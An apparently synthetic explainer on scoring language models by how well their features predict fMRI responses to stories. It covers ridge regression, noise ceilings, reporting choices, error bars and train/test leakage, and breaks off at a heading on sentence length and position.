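# Evaluating language models by how well they predict fMRI responses, and what this shows about interpretability

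## What brain prediction measures and what interpretability means

A language model is a program that reads a text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Brain prediction evaluates such a model by testing how well the numbers it computes from a story predict the brain activity of people who hear or read the same story. The recordings often come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain without surgery. Neuroscientists developed brain prediction to find out which parts of the brain respond to which properties of language. Some researchers now also cite a high score as evidence that a language model resembles the brain. Others build a model whose workings people can read, such as the generalized induction head, and cite its score as evidence that a readable model can also be useful. Whether the scores support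 either conclusion depends on what the scanner records and what the researchers mean by "interpretable".

### What fMRI records

An fMRI scanner measures the effects of neural activity on the blood rather than the firing of neurons itself. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Soares, Magalhães and colleagues, 2016) explains that when neurons become more active, they use more energy and blood flow to them increases. This raises the share of oxygen-rich blood in the area, which strengthens the magnetic resonance signal. The resulting blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal combines changes in blood flow, blood volume and oxygenation.

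The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records one number per voxel in each image. In *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*, LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023) released a widely useful dataset from eight people who each listened to 27 autobiographical stories, a little over six hours in all. The scanner recorded more than 80,000 voxels per brain, each 2.6 millimetres a side. Cortical grey matter holds roughly 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, according to *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success*, so a model that predicts the response of a voxel containing only grey matter is predicting a combined signal from about 880,000 neurons.

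Timing is the other difficulty. In the data of LeBel and colleagues, the interval between successive brain images, called the repetition time or TR, is two seconds, and a storyteller says about six words in that time. According to Soares and colleagues, the blood response peaks five to six seconds after the stimulus and returns to baseline at about twelve, with a small dip afterwards. The storyteller says about 36 words while the response to a single word rises and falls, so each brain image reflects responses to many words.

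Researchers have to match the text to an fMRI signal that is delayed and spread out over time. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* uses the simplest method for one set of story recordings, pairing each image with the text from four seconds earlier. LeBel and colleagues instead use text features from two, four, six and eight seconds earlier and let the fitting procedure weight each delay separately, so the shape of the response can vary between voxels. Other recording methods, such as magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by neural activity, track the brain's response to language much faster but locate it less precisely.

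Better scanners will not remove all of these limits. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) traces the most serious ones to the brain's circuitry. Simultaneous recordings of electrical activity and BOLD in the visual cortex of monkeys showed that BOLD reflects the input to a region and the processing inside it more than the spikes the region sends out. In some cases the BOLD response kept its full strength while spiking had stopped. The signal may also fail to distinguish excitation from inhibition. A model that predicted a voxel perfectly would therefore have predicted something close to the energy demand of a large population of cells, which quite different computations could produce.

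### What a language model offers for comparison

A language model processes text in stages, and researchers can record the numbers it produces at any stage. The model first replaces each word, or fragment of a word, with a fixed list of numbers called its embedding. "Bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. A series of layers then updates the list, each using information from the preceding words, and after a few layers "bank" has different numbers in the two sentences. These intermediate lists are called hidden states. A model with 48 layers produces 48 of them for each occurrence of a word, and researchers have to choose which to use.

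The model uses its last hidden state to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The probability it gave to the word that came next can also serve as a feature, usually as surprisal, the negative logarithm of that probability. Surprisal is large when the model gave the word a low probability.

Any such set of numbers is a feature space, and it need not come from a neural network. The code accompanying LeBel and colleagues' dataset includes Eng1000, which describes each word by 985 numbers based on how often it occurs near common English words. It also includes word rate, a feature space with only one number, the count of words spoken in each stretch of time.

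### From nouns to stories

An encoding model predicts brain responses from text. Researchers represent a story in a feature space, reduce the features to one set per brain image, and find the weighted sum of features that best matches each voxel's measured response. They usually do this with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. They then compute the features of a new story, predict each voxel's response to it, and correlate the prediction with the measurement. Noise in the recording limits how high this voxel correlation can be, and the limit is called the noise ceiling. LeBel and colleagues describe the feature space as a hypothesis about the kind of information a voxel represents, so a good prediction on new material supports that hypothesis. Decoding is the reverse procedure, which predicts the text from brain responses. *Deep Neural Networks and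 Brain Alignment* (Oota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) surveys both.

In 2008, before today's language models existed, Mitchell and colleagues predicted fMRI responses to 60 nouns in nine participants, as described in the survey *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard, 2023). They represented each noun by its co-occurrence with other words and used linear regression to predict fMRI images from those representations. To test the model, they held out two nouns at a time, predicted an image for each, and checked whether the predictions matched the correct images better than the swapped ones. The model did better than the 50% expected from guessing. This test is lenient because even crude predictions pass if they fit the correct images better than the swapped ones, and Karamolegkou and colleagues suspect that such matching scores are less conservative than the alternatives.

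Wehbe and colleagues moved from single nouns to continuous text in 2014. Eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter* in the scanner, and the researchers described each word with 195 features, ranging from its visual properties to its role in the discourse. In a companion study the same year, they used MEG instead of fMRI and took features, including hidden states and word probabilities, from a recurrent network. This early type of neural language model reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier words.

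Huth and colleagues gave the method much of its present form in 2016. They recorded seven people listening to spoken stories and represented each word as a vector of 985 co-occurrence values. They then fitted a separate regression for each voxel and correlated its predicted responses with the measured ones. Three or four underlying dimensions explained a significant amount of the variation. Two years later, Jain and Huth ran recurrent language models on the same recordings. The models' contextual features for each word, which depend on the preceding words, predicted brain responses significantly better than static word embeddings did.

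Each number in a co-occurrence vector has a label, because it records how a word occurs with another word that a person can look up. The numbers in a hidden state have no such labels. Researchers therefore got better predictions from features they could not read as they moved from word embeddings to recurrent networks and then to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. This gave them a reason to want models that predict well and also have readable features.

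### Readable models, added explanations and faithful ones

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability broadly, as the ability to explain or present a system in terms that people understand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objects that papers routinely call a model interpretable without saying in what sense, though the word covers several separate ideas. He mainly distinguishes transparency, where people can follow how the model itself works, from post-hoc explanation, where some additional method explains the outputs of a model that may remain opaque.

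Lipton divides transparency into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person could work through every step from the input to the output, using the model's parameters, in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure, for instance because they can prove that the procedure arrives at a unique solution.

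A voxelwise encoding model can have some of these properties without the others. Ridge regression has a unique solution, so the fitting procedure is transparent whatever the features are. With Eng1000, the inputs also have meanings. But 985 features at four delays give each voxel 3,940 weights, too many for a person to simulate the model mentally. If hidden states replace Eng1000, the inputs no longer have those meanings, although the map to the voxel is still linear. Lipton argues that linear models are not interpretable by default, because with enough inputs, or obscure ones, they can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A weight can also mislead even when it is readable. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. A voxel's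 weights can have the same problem because features of natural language overlap heavily.

Post-hoc explanation adds an account of a model without changing the model itself. The account might be a sentence in plain English, a map of the inputs that mattered most, or a list of similar cases. This approach is attractive because it doesn't reduce predictive performance, but an account can be plausible without being faithful, meaning that it may not describe what the model computes. Lipton discusses a system in which one model chooses actions and a second model, trained to reproduce explanations given by human players, explains the strategy in words. The second model could become very good at sounding like a player without explaining why the first model acted as it did.

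The same can happen with features that predict brain responses. Suppose a researcher looks at the phrases that most strongly activate one direction in a hidden state, finds mentions of mothers and brothers, and labels the direction "family". Readers will find the label persuasive, and more so if the direction correlates highly with responses in a suitable brain region, but neither the label nor the correlation establishes that the model computes anything about families. This problem is smaller for a model that is readable by construction, because the steps people read are the steps the model takes. People can still misread those steps, as with the flu vaccine.

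Lipton asks authors to define interpretability before claiming that a model has it. If they claim the model is transparent, they can show this directly. If their claim concerns an added explanation, they should state what the explanation is for and give evidence that it serves that purpose.

### Three ways to evaluate interpretability

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of interpretability by who takes part and what they do. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts carry out the real task. For a model meant to help with diagnosis, doctors use it to make diagnoses, and researchers check whether they catch more errors or learn something new. A natural baseline is how much an explanation from another human would have helped. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence, but it is also the most expensive.

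A human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or use an explanation, an input and the model's output to say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In the prediction task, the correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even if that is factually wrong, so the task measures how well people understand the model rather than how accurate it is.

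A functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal property, such as sparsity (how few features a model uses), as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. It involves no human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of model, but they also allow it when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical. One of their examples is improving the predictive performance of a model that others have already shown to be interpretable.

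A voxel correlation is a functionally grounded evaluation, even though all of its data come from people. The person in the scanner listens to a story and never sees the model, its features or any explanation of them. Their brain responses are only the target of the prediction, so the correlation doesn't test whether they understand the model. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard, a good correlation adds to the case for a model's interpretability only if someone has already shown, in studies with people, that models of that type are interpretable. Otherwise it measures only predictive performance.

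Researchers in this field could test interpretability with people. Lay participants could read a model's features for a sentence and try to say whether the model's predicted response in a given brain region goes up or down. Neuroscientists could work with the model for a month, and colleagues could check whether the neuroscientists had found anything they would have missed with a black box.

### One correlation, two claims

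Researchers commonly combine the correlations from thousands of voxels into a single brain score. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, notes that people often take a higher score to mean a more brain-like model. A brain-like model represents or computes language in ways similar to the brain, while an interpretable model is one that people can understand, so a model can have either property without the other.

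Word rate, a feature space that consists of a count of words, is easy to understand completely, but it doesn't follow a story the way a listener does. It tracks the rhythm of speech closely enough that LeBel and colleagues recommend using it to remove the effects of merely hearing speech from an analysis. Conversely, software that copied a listener's language areas connection by connection would be as brain-like as a model can get, but it would be as hard to understand as the brain, which Lipton counts among the black boxes.

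A good prediction score does not by itself show that a language model works like the brain. Models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, which processes speech sounds. Toneva attributes this to word length. Words with more letters tend to have more speech sounds, so a model whose hidden states encode the number of letters can predict activity in a region that tracks those sounds. Her group recognised this correlation because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. In regions they understand less, researchers could easily mistake a similar correlation for a shared mechanism.

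## Fitting and scoring a model that predicts voxel responses

Researchers make a series of choices to compute a brain score, and published papers differ at nearly every step. In *LITcoder*, Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) compared four representative papers and found that no two used the same pipeline. LITcoder is also an open-source library in which researchers can change one step and keep the rest fixed. Binhuraib and colleagues used it to measure how much several of these choices matter.

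### The recordings

The story-listening dataset of LeBel and colleagues, publicly available on OpenNeuro as ds003020, suits this procedure because it holds so much data per person. Researchers usually fit the model on 26 of the 27 stories and test it on the remaining one, a ten-minute story called "Where There's Smoke". Participants heard that story once in each of five scanning sessions, and the repeats let researchers estimate how much of a voxel's response is noise. Three of the eight participants later heard more stories, which brought their total to almost 16 hours.

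The amount of data per person matters because researchers fit a separate model to each voxel of each person. When LeBel and colleagues fitted Eng1000 on more and more stories, the average correlation rose for every participant before levelling off. The weights of models trained on separate sets of stories also became more alike, which is important for interpreting them.

Other datasets include more people but less data from each. *The "Narratives" fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension* (Nastase, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes 891 scans from 345 people, an average of between two and three each. The larger sample helps researchers test whether an effect holds across people, but they have much less data to fit each person's model.

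Some researchers use isolated sentences instead of stories. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) analyses data from eight people who heard 200 unrelated sentences three times each in a 7-tesla scanner, which has a stronger magnet than the 3-tesla scanner used for the LeBel data. A statistical model first reduces each voxel's response to a sentence to a single number. The researchers then average the three repeats and compute one set of features per sentence, so they don't have to work out which word produced which part of a drawn-out signal.

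The drawback is that each voxel has only 200 data points, compared with more than 9,000 in the story data. LeBel and colleagues also object that isolated sentences lack the context in which people normally understand language, and that small sets of stimuli cover few of the features a researcher might want to study. The missing context limits comparisons between models, because an advantage that comes from using text several sentences back can't show up when the sentences are unrelated.

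### Features, layer and context

The layer of a language model that best predicts voxel responses depends on the brain region. Binhuraib and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. Its middle layer best predicted responses in the language network, while its word embeddings, before any layer had added context, best predicted those in the primary auditory cortex. When a paper reports a single best layer, that result is therefore specific to the model and the voxels tested.

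Choosing the layer can also inflate the score. If researchers try all 48 layers of a model on the test story and report the highest result, part of that result is luck. They can avoid this by choosing the layer, and every other setting they tune, on training stories and using the test story once.

A hidden state also depends on how much preceding text the model received. Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, gave GPT-2 models 20 words at a time and found that longer contexts did not substantially improve the predictions. Their participants read a chapter of *Harry Potter* at one word every half second, so each two-second image covered four words, and the window moved four words per image. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, also used 20 words but skipped the four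 most recent, because the blood response lags behind the speech.

LITcoder has three ways of moving the context window through a story. The window can slide forward at every word, so that each word after the opening has the same amount of context. It can jump forward by half its length whenever it fills up, which saves computation but gives some words twice as much context as others. It can also empty completely and start again, which leaves the first word after each reset with no context. A researcher comparing two models should give both the same text and move the window the same way, because otherwise a difference in context may look like a difference between the models.

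### From words to brain images

Researchers have to combine the features of the six or so words per image into one set. The simplest ways are to add them, average them, or keep only the last. LeBel and colleagues instead treat each word as a spike at its midpoint in time, with a height equal to the feature's value. They then apply a Lanczos filter, which removes changes too fast for the scanner to capture, and take the filtered value at the time of each image. With one image every two seconds, the filter's cut-off is 0.25 cycles per second.

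With the Lanczos filter, a word on the boundary between two images contributes equally to both. If researchers instead average the words in two-second bins, two words a hundredth of a second apart can count wholly towards different images. Using the filter assumes that the brain's total response is the sum of its responses to the separate words. Since the filter adds words rather than averaging them, faster speech produces larger sums, and every feature partly reflects the speed of speech.

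Binhuraib and colleagues compared the four methods with GPT-2 small on the LeBel stories, a story from the Narratives collection and an audiobook of *The Little Prince*. Keeping only the last word consistently scored worse than the other three methods, even though a language model's last hidden state already depends on the words before it. Adding and averaging gave similar scores, and the Lanczos filter matched or slightly beat them.

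### Delayed copies of the features

To account for the slow blood response, researchers give the regression several delayed copies of the features. With four delays, it predicts the image at 30 seconds from the features at 28, 26, 24 and 22 seconds. If h(t) stands for the features at image t, the row of inputs for that image is

[h(t−1), h(t−2), h(t−3), h(t−4)]

The weights of one feature in a voxel, plotted against delay, show the shape of the blood response in that voxel. The tutorial *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) shows that delays improve prediction and that the recovered shapes differ between voxels, so a single standard response curve would fit some voxels badly.

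Each delay adds a full copy of the features, so more delays are not always better. LeBel and colleagues consider four enough. In the LITcoder tests, scores on the LeBel stories and *The Little Prince* stopped improving once the delays reached 9 to 12 seconds, and longer windows made little difference or lowered the scores.

### Ridge regression

The delayed features give the regression many weights to estimate. Gemma 2 2B, the Google model that Lepori and colleagues used, has hidden states of 2,304 numbers. With four delays, the regression has 9,216 weights per voxel. Singh and colleagues had 9,461 training images for the one LeBel participant they analysed, so a researcher using Gemma on the same data would have about one image per weight. With so few images, ordinary regression would fit much of the noise in the training data and predict responses to new stories poorly.

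The penalty in ridge regression reduces this problem. Let y be the voxel's measured responses, X the table of delayed features with one row per image, and w the weights. Ridge regression finds the weights that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error on the training stories. The second is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a penalty α, which the researcher sets. The solution is

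w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. With α at zero, this is ordinary least squares.

The penalty shrinks the weights. Suppose a model has one feature, the products of feature and response add up to 8, and the squared feature values add up to 10. Without a penalty, the weight is 8/10, or 0.8. With α at 10, it is 8/(10 + 10), or 0.4. The predictions are half as large, but they still rise and fall at the same moments. If the researcher adds an exact duplicate of the feature, ridge regression splits the weight equally between the two copies. The features of natural language overlap in this way, so a small weight does not show that a feature is irrelevant to the voxel.

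Researchers choose α by testing a range of values on part of the training data. LeBel and colleagues' code cuts the training stories into blocks of 40 images, sets aside about a fifth of them at random, fits on the rest, and repeats this with other random selections. Each block lasts 80 seconds, several times longer than the blood response, so most of the images set aside are well separated in time from those used for fitting.

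The same code lets users choose whether each voxel gets its own penalty. Separate penalties usually predict better, but they leave the weights of different voxels on different scales. A shared penalty is therefore better for comparing weights across the brain, despite a slightly lower score. Users also choose whether to select the penalty by correlation or by explained variance. LeBel and colleagues warn that this choice can make a large difference. A heavily penalised model makes tiny predictions, which may correlate well with the response even though they explain very little of its variance.

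A single penalty can work poorly when researchers combine several feature spaces, such as word rate and hidden states. Banded ridge regression gives each feature space its own penalty, so it can shrink the weights on an unhelpful space without shrinking the others. Dupré la Tour and colleagues demonstrate this with brain recordings of people watching silent film clips. When used alone, labels for the objects and actions on screen predicted responses even in early visual areas, because certain objects tend to come with certain kinds of movement. Once the researchers added movement features, the labels predicted responses only in areas that respond to categories such as faces and bodies. Their himalaya software package fits these models on graphics processors, which helps when modeling one brain takes about 100,000 regressions.

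### Holding out whole stories

Researchers test the model on a whole story left out of the fitting. fMRI images taken close together in time resemble each other, so if the images were split at random, the model could score well without capturing any language. A new story also tests whether the weights carry over to another speaker and topic.

LeBel and colleagues point out that a voxel may respond to something that never comes up in the single test story, "Where There's Smoke", in which case a good model of that voxel will look bad. They suggest leaving out each training story in turn, fitting on the others, and pooling the predictions. Merlin and Toneva did much the same with the four parts of their *Harry Potter* chapter, and chose the penalty by cross-validating again within the training parts.

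Leaving out each story in turn tests the models on more material, but participants heard those stories only once, so the responses are noisier. In *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension*, Hari, Binhuraib and colleagues (2026) tested the same models both ways on the LeBel data. Scores were slightly lower across the stories heard once than on the repeated test story, which the researchers attribute to averaging the responses to the repeated story.

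### The correlation between prediction and measurement

For each voxel, researchers compare the predicted time course p with the measured one y by computing the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(y − ȳ)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(y − ȳ)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

where the sums run over the images of the test story, and ȳ and p̄ are the two averages.

A voxel's measured responses to five images might be 1.0, −0.5, 0.2, −1.1 and 0.4, and the predictions 0.3, 0.1, 0.0, −0.4 and 0.0. Both sets average zero. The products add up to 0.69, the squared responses to 2.66, and the squared predictions to 0.26, so the correlation r is 0.69/√(2.66 × 0.26), or about 0.83. The correlation is high even though the predictions are far too small, such as 0.3 for a response of 1.0 and −0.4 for a response of −1.1. Multiplying every prediction by ten would make them far too large but leave r at 0.83.

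The coefficient of determination, R², does take the size of the predictions into account. It is one minus the ratio of the squared errors to the squared deviations of the responses from their average. In the example, that is 1 − 1.54/2.66, or 0.42. With the predictions ten times larger, it falls to about −4.6, which means the model does much worse than predicting the average every time. Squaring the correlation gives 0.69 in both cases. Some papers use "R²" for the squared correlation and others for the coefficient of determination, so readers have to check which one a paper reports.

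Hari and colleagues found the same mismatch in real recordings, where their model tracked several signals closely over time but got the amplitude clearly wrong. They suggest that standardising each recording and using a ridge penalty both contribute. Ignoring scale does little harm when the question is whether a feature space carries information about a voxel, since LeBel and colleagues rescale every voxel to the same variance anyway. Scale matters more for predicting how strongly a sentence will activate a region.

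A correlation must also be compared with chance. Two unrelated series of five independent points would have a correlation of at least 0.83, positive or negative, about 8% of the time. A test story has around 300 images, but they are not independent, because the blood signal changes slowly. LeBel and colleagues therefore cut the measured time course into blocks of ten images, then repeatedly shuffle the blocks and recompute the correlation. This preserves most of the signal's slow variation but breaks its link to the story. They then correct for having tested more than 80,000 voxels.

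A model can pass such a test even when its predictions are weak. Hari and colleagues analyzed 100 combined signals per person instead of voxels. In the participant with the weakest results, 89 of the 100 were significant, but their average correlation was only 0.10.

### The noise ceiling

To calculate a voxel's noise ceiling, suppose its response is the sum of a part that recurs every time the person hears the story and a part that does not. The best possible model predicts the recurring part exactly, and its correlation with the measured response is the square root of the share of variance that recurs:

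noise ceiling = √(repeatable variance / total variance)

If 4% of a voxel's variance is repeatable, the ceiling on correlation is √0.04, or 0.2. A model with a raw correlation of 0.1 has reached half the ceiling. It has also explained 1% of the variance (0.1 squared), which is a quarter of the 4% that any model could explain. Both fractions are correct, but the one based on correlation is twice as large.

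Researchers estimate the ceiling from repeated hearings. They can average the responses from one half of the repeats, do the same for the other half, and correlate the two averages. If that correlation is c, and c is positive, the ceiling for the average of all repeats is

√(2 / (1 + 1/c))

so a c of 0.5 gives a ceiling of 0.82. Dividing a voxel's raw correlation by its ceiling gives the normalised correlation. This becomes unstable in noisy voxels, where the ceiling is close to zero and the result can exceed 1. LeBel and colleagues avoid that by never dividing by less than 0.3, a value they chose from simulations. Under their rule, the voxel with a ceiling of 0.2 and a raw correlation of 0.1 scores 0.33 instead of 0.5.

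The ceiling also depends on how many repeats the researchers average. If 4% of the variance is repeatable in a single hearing and the noise is independent each time, averaging five hearings raises the repeatable share to 17% and the ceiling to 0.42. Ten hearings raise the ceiling to 0.54. This affects comparisons between papers that use the same story. The original dataset has five hearings of "Where There's Smoke", whereas *The human language processing system straightens natural speech* has ten for three of its participants. The same model could have a higher raw correlation on the second dataset just because of the extra hearings.

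A voxel's ceiling reflects all responses that recur when the story is played again, including responses to the speaker's voice and the sounds of the words. A text-only model may therefore fall short of the ceiling in auditory areas for reasons unrelated to how well it handles language. Responses that occur only on the first hearing, such as surprise at the ending, count as noise.

Many researchers also use repeatability to decide which voxels to analyse, and their thresholds differ widely. Antonello and Huth (2022), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, kept voxels in which the average response explained at least 5% of the variance, which corresponds to a ceiling of roughly 0.22 for a single hearing. Lepori and colleagues required the standard deviation of the repeatable signal to be at least 0.4 times that of the noise, which implies a ceiling of about 0.57 when three repeats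 are averaged. A voxel that easily counts as reliable under the first threshold may therefore fail the second.

### How reporting changes the headline

By this stage, researchers have one correlation per voxel and want a single number. Suppose two models differ only in the best-predicted tenth of the brain, where model A reaches a correlation of 0.30 and model B reaches 0.33. Both reach 0.02 everywhere else, and the ceiling in the best tenth is 0.6. The same result can then appear in any of these forms:

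| What the paper reports | Model A | Model B | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean r, all voxels | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.003 | 6% |
| Mean r, best 10% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 10% |
| Mean r², best 10% | 0.090 | 0.109 | 0.019 | 21% |
| r divided by ceiling, best 10% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Share of explainable variance, best 10% | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 21% |

A paper could truthfully report the same result as a 21% improvement or as a gain of 0.003 in correlation. Relative gains are especially unstable when the baseline is low, since going from 0.01 to 0.02 is a 100% improvement. Readers need the raw correlations of both models and a description of the voxels included in the average.

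Averages over the whole brain are low because most of the brain does not respond to the story. Merlin and Toneva give this explanation for their own whole-brain results, which include many noisy voxels. They then report percentage gains in language regions after removing voxels with a very low noise ceiling. Restricting the average this way is reasonable if the choice of voxels does not depend on how well the model predicted them.

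Picking the voxels with the highest test correlations and then averaging those same correlations makes models look better than they are, though it need not favour one model over another. Singh and colleagues report averages over all 95,556 voxels of one participant and over the 1% and 5% with the highest test correlations. If their 291 test images were independent and no voxel carried any signal, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.16 for the top 1% and 0.12 for the top 5%. Real images are not independent, which widens the range of chance correlations. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing voxels by their noise ceiling or by their scores on separate validation stories.

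Brain-Score, an older platform for ranking models, fixes every pipeline choice when someone adds a dataset or model. Binhuraib and colleagues designed LITcoder to make dozens of choices easy to vary, and they see the two as complementary. Varying the choices is the better way to learn whether a result is robust, but it also makes it easier to find the one combination that favours a new model, so a researcher should settle the pipeline before looking at the test story.

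### What an error bar covers

An error bar shows how much a result would vary if researchers repeated the study with a new sample. Its width depends on whether they treat voxels, people or stories as the sample.

Singh and colleagues report standard errors below 0.0015 for their averages. They do not say what the errors were calculated across, but with one participant and 291 test images, it was most likely voxels. This calculation treats voxels as independent, although neighbouring voxels share both signal and noise, and all of them come from one brain listening to the same few minutes of speech. Dividing each voxel into eight smaller ones could make the standard error nearly three times smaller without providing any more information about other people or other stories.

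The spread between people is much larger. Hari and colleagues list an average correlation for each of the eight LeBel participants. These range from 0.09 to 0.20, with a mean of 0.14 and a standard error across participants of about 0.013. Part of this spread comes from recording quality rather than from how people process language. In all three datasets that Binhuraib and colleagues examined, participants who moved their heads more had lower scores.

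Researchers comparing two models can remove much of this variation by taking the difference between the models' scores within each person. If each model were equally likely to score higher in any given participant, the probability that the same model would score higher in all eight would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%. With only the three participants who heard the extended set of stories, that probability would be 25%. The extra hours of data improve each person's model, but three people are too few for this test to show that the difference holds in general.

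Dupré la Tour and colleagues defend small samples by arguing that each participant has their own training and test data, and so provides a complete replication of every test. They argue that the results therefore generalise to new people and new stimuli. When an effect appears in every participant, the argument is strong for new people, but it is weaker for new stories if everyone heard the same test story. If "Where There's Smoke" happened to suit model B, perhaps because of the story's subject or repeated phrases, model B would score higher in all eight participants for the same reason.

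To support a claim about new stories, researchers have to test on several stories and report how the difference varies between them. With data from several people and several stories, they can resample both or fit a statistical model that accounts for variation in both. Either method usually gives a wider error bar than one computed over voxels.

Papers also use error bars for other purposes. In LeBel and colleagues' plot of performance against the number of stories, the bands show how results varied over 15 random selections of training stories. Binhuraib and colleagues plot the standard error over participants, while Hari and colleagues plot the standard deviation, which for eight people is almost three times as wide. If a caption says only "error bars show standard error", readers can't tell whether the error was calculated over participants, selections of stories or something else.

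### Alternatives to single voxels

Scoring each voxel separately keeps the most spatial detail, but single voxels are noisy and their positions do not correspond exactly between people. Researchers studying a known brain system often average within regions instead. To find a person's language regions, they run a short localiser task and look for voxels that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Lepori and colleagues used such a task and took the top 10% of voxels within each of five broad zones of the left hemisphere.

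LeBel and colleagues ran localisers for vision, movement and hearing. They outlined Broca's area, a region involved in speech, using a task in which participants silently made up a story, but they ran no contrast between sentences and made-up words. Researchers who use these data can instead use an atlas, based on scans of more than 800 people, that gives the probability that each location belongs to the language network. Binhuraib and colleagues take the top 10% of locations in this atlas. This method needs no extra scanning, but it will include some irrelevant tissue in anyone whose language regions lie in unusual places.

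Hari and colleagues tried to identify individual regions without a localiser. They used independent component analysis, which separates a recording into components, each a spatial pattern with its own time course. They found 100 components per person from three stories, fitted encoding models to the components' time courses in 22 other stories, and tested the models on the story "Where There's Smoke". The component that best matched the auditory network reached an average correlation of 0.59, the language component 0.52 and the visual component 0.18. Voxel scores in the same areas were far lower.

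Most of that difference may not come from a better model of the brain. Combining voxels cancels noise, which raises the ceiling. If 100 voxels shared the same signal, with 4% repeatable variance each and independent noise, their average would be about 81% repeatable, and the ceiling would rise from 0.2 to 0.9. Real noise is partly shared, so the gain is smaller, but a correlation of 0.5 for a component and a mean of 0.1 over voxels could still come from equally good feature spaces. A fairer comparison is with models of the average signal in a fixed region. For hearing and vision, these did about as well as the component models. For language they did worse, as one would expect if the language network's position varies between people.

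Researchers can also skip the regression and compare similarity matrices. With 200 sentences, for example, they compute how much each pair differs in the model's features and in a brain region's responses, then correlate the two lists of 19,900 differences. Oota and colleagues include this approach in their survey of evaluation methods. Centred kernel alignment, a related measure, also compares two sets of similarities.

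These methods fit no weights, so they can't produce a match by flexibly combining thousands of features. But in the simplest versions every feature affects the score, so a model may score poorly when the information relevant to the brain takes up only a small part of its hidden state. Ridge regression could pick that part out. The 19,900 pairs also come from only 200 sentences, so treating them as independent repeats the mistake of treating voxels as independent. The comparison produces one number for a whole region, so a researcher still needs an encoding model to find out which features drive the match in which voxels.

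## Ruling out signals that have nothing to do with language

A model can predict a person's responses to a new story even if its features capture nothing about language. This happens when a confound, a third variable such as the time since the scan began, varies with both the features and the brain signal. Testing on a new story often doesn't remove the confound, because it is present in that story too.

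In an influential 2021 study, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, scored highest, and on one dataset it accounted for all the variance not due to noise. Some took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT-2, may be optimised to predict the next word. Untrained models with random weights also predicted brain responses well, which led to speculation that the transformer architecture alone makes a model more brain-like. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same three datasets and traced much of the scores to the timing, length and position of the text.

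### Test sentences with neighbours in the training data

Feghhi and colleagues focused on the dataset with the near-perfect score, which Pereira and colleagues had recorded. Nine people in one experiment and six in another read passages of three or four sentences. Each sentence appeared for four seconds, with a four-second gap before the next, and the researchers used one brain image per sentence. The blood response outlasts that gap, so the image for one sentence contains part of the response to the previous sentence.

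Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random. If researchers hold out a random fifth of the sentences, a test sentence from a four-sentence passage has a better than 99% chance of having at least one neighbour from that passage in the training set. The regression can then score well by predicting a response similar to the neighbour's, which only requires features that are alike within a passage and different between passages. Nastase makes the same point in *Open reviews* (2025) about almost any time series, since neighbouring samples tend to be correlated (autocorrelation).

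Feghhi and colleagues measured the leak with features that contain no words. They gave each sentence its own feature, equal to 1 for that sentence and 0 for the rest, and then blurred the values across neighbouring sentences in the same passage. With random splits, these features predicted brain responses better than GPT-2 XL did in both experiments, and accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained. In another of the three datasets, in which five people listened to stories, the features' R² was about 100 times that of GPT-2 XL.

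Contiguous splits fix this by keeping each passage or story entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The blurred features then predict nothing, because each passage has its own features and those of a test passage are zero throughout training, so the regression never learns a weight for them. This also makes the blurred features an easy test for other pipelines. If they predict anything, information is leaking between the training and test sets.

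The leak also changed which layers looked best. With random splits, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers scored highest and its middle layers lowest, while contiguous splits reversed the order. The two sets of layer scores correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Comparing layers with random splits could therefore lead to the opposite of the right conclusion. In the five-person story data, GPT-2 XL predicted none of the 60 brain regions better than chance once the splits were contiguous.

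Studies that hold out whole stories, as researchers usually do with the data of LeBel and colleagues, avoid this particular problem.

### Sentence length and position

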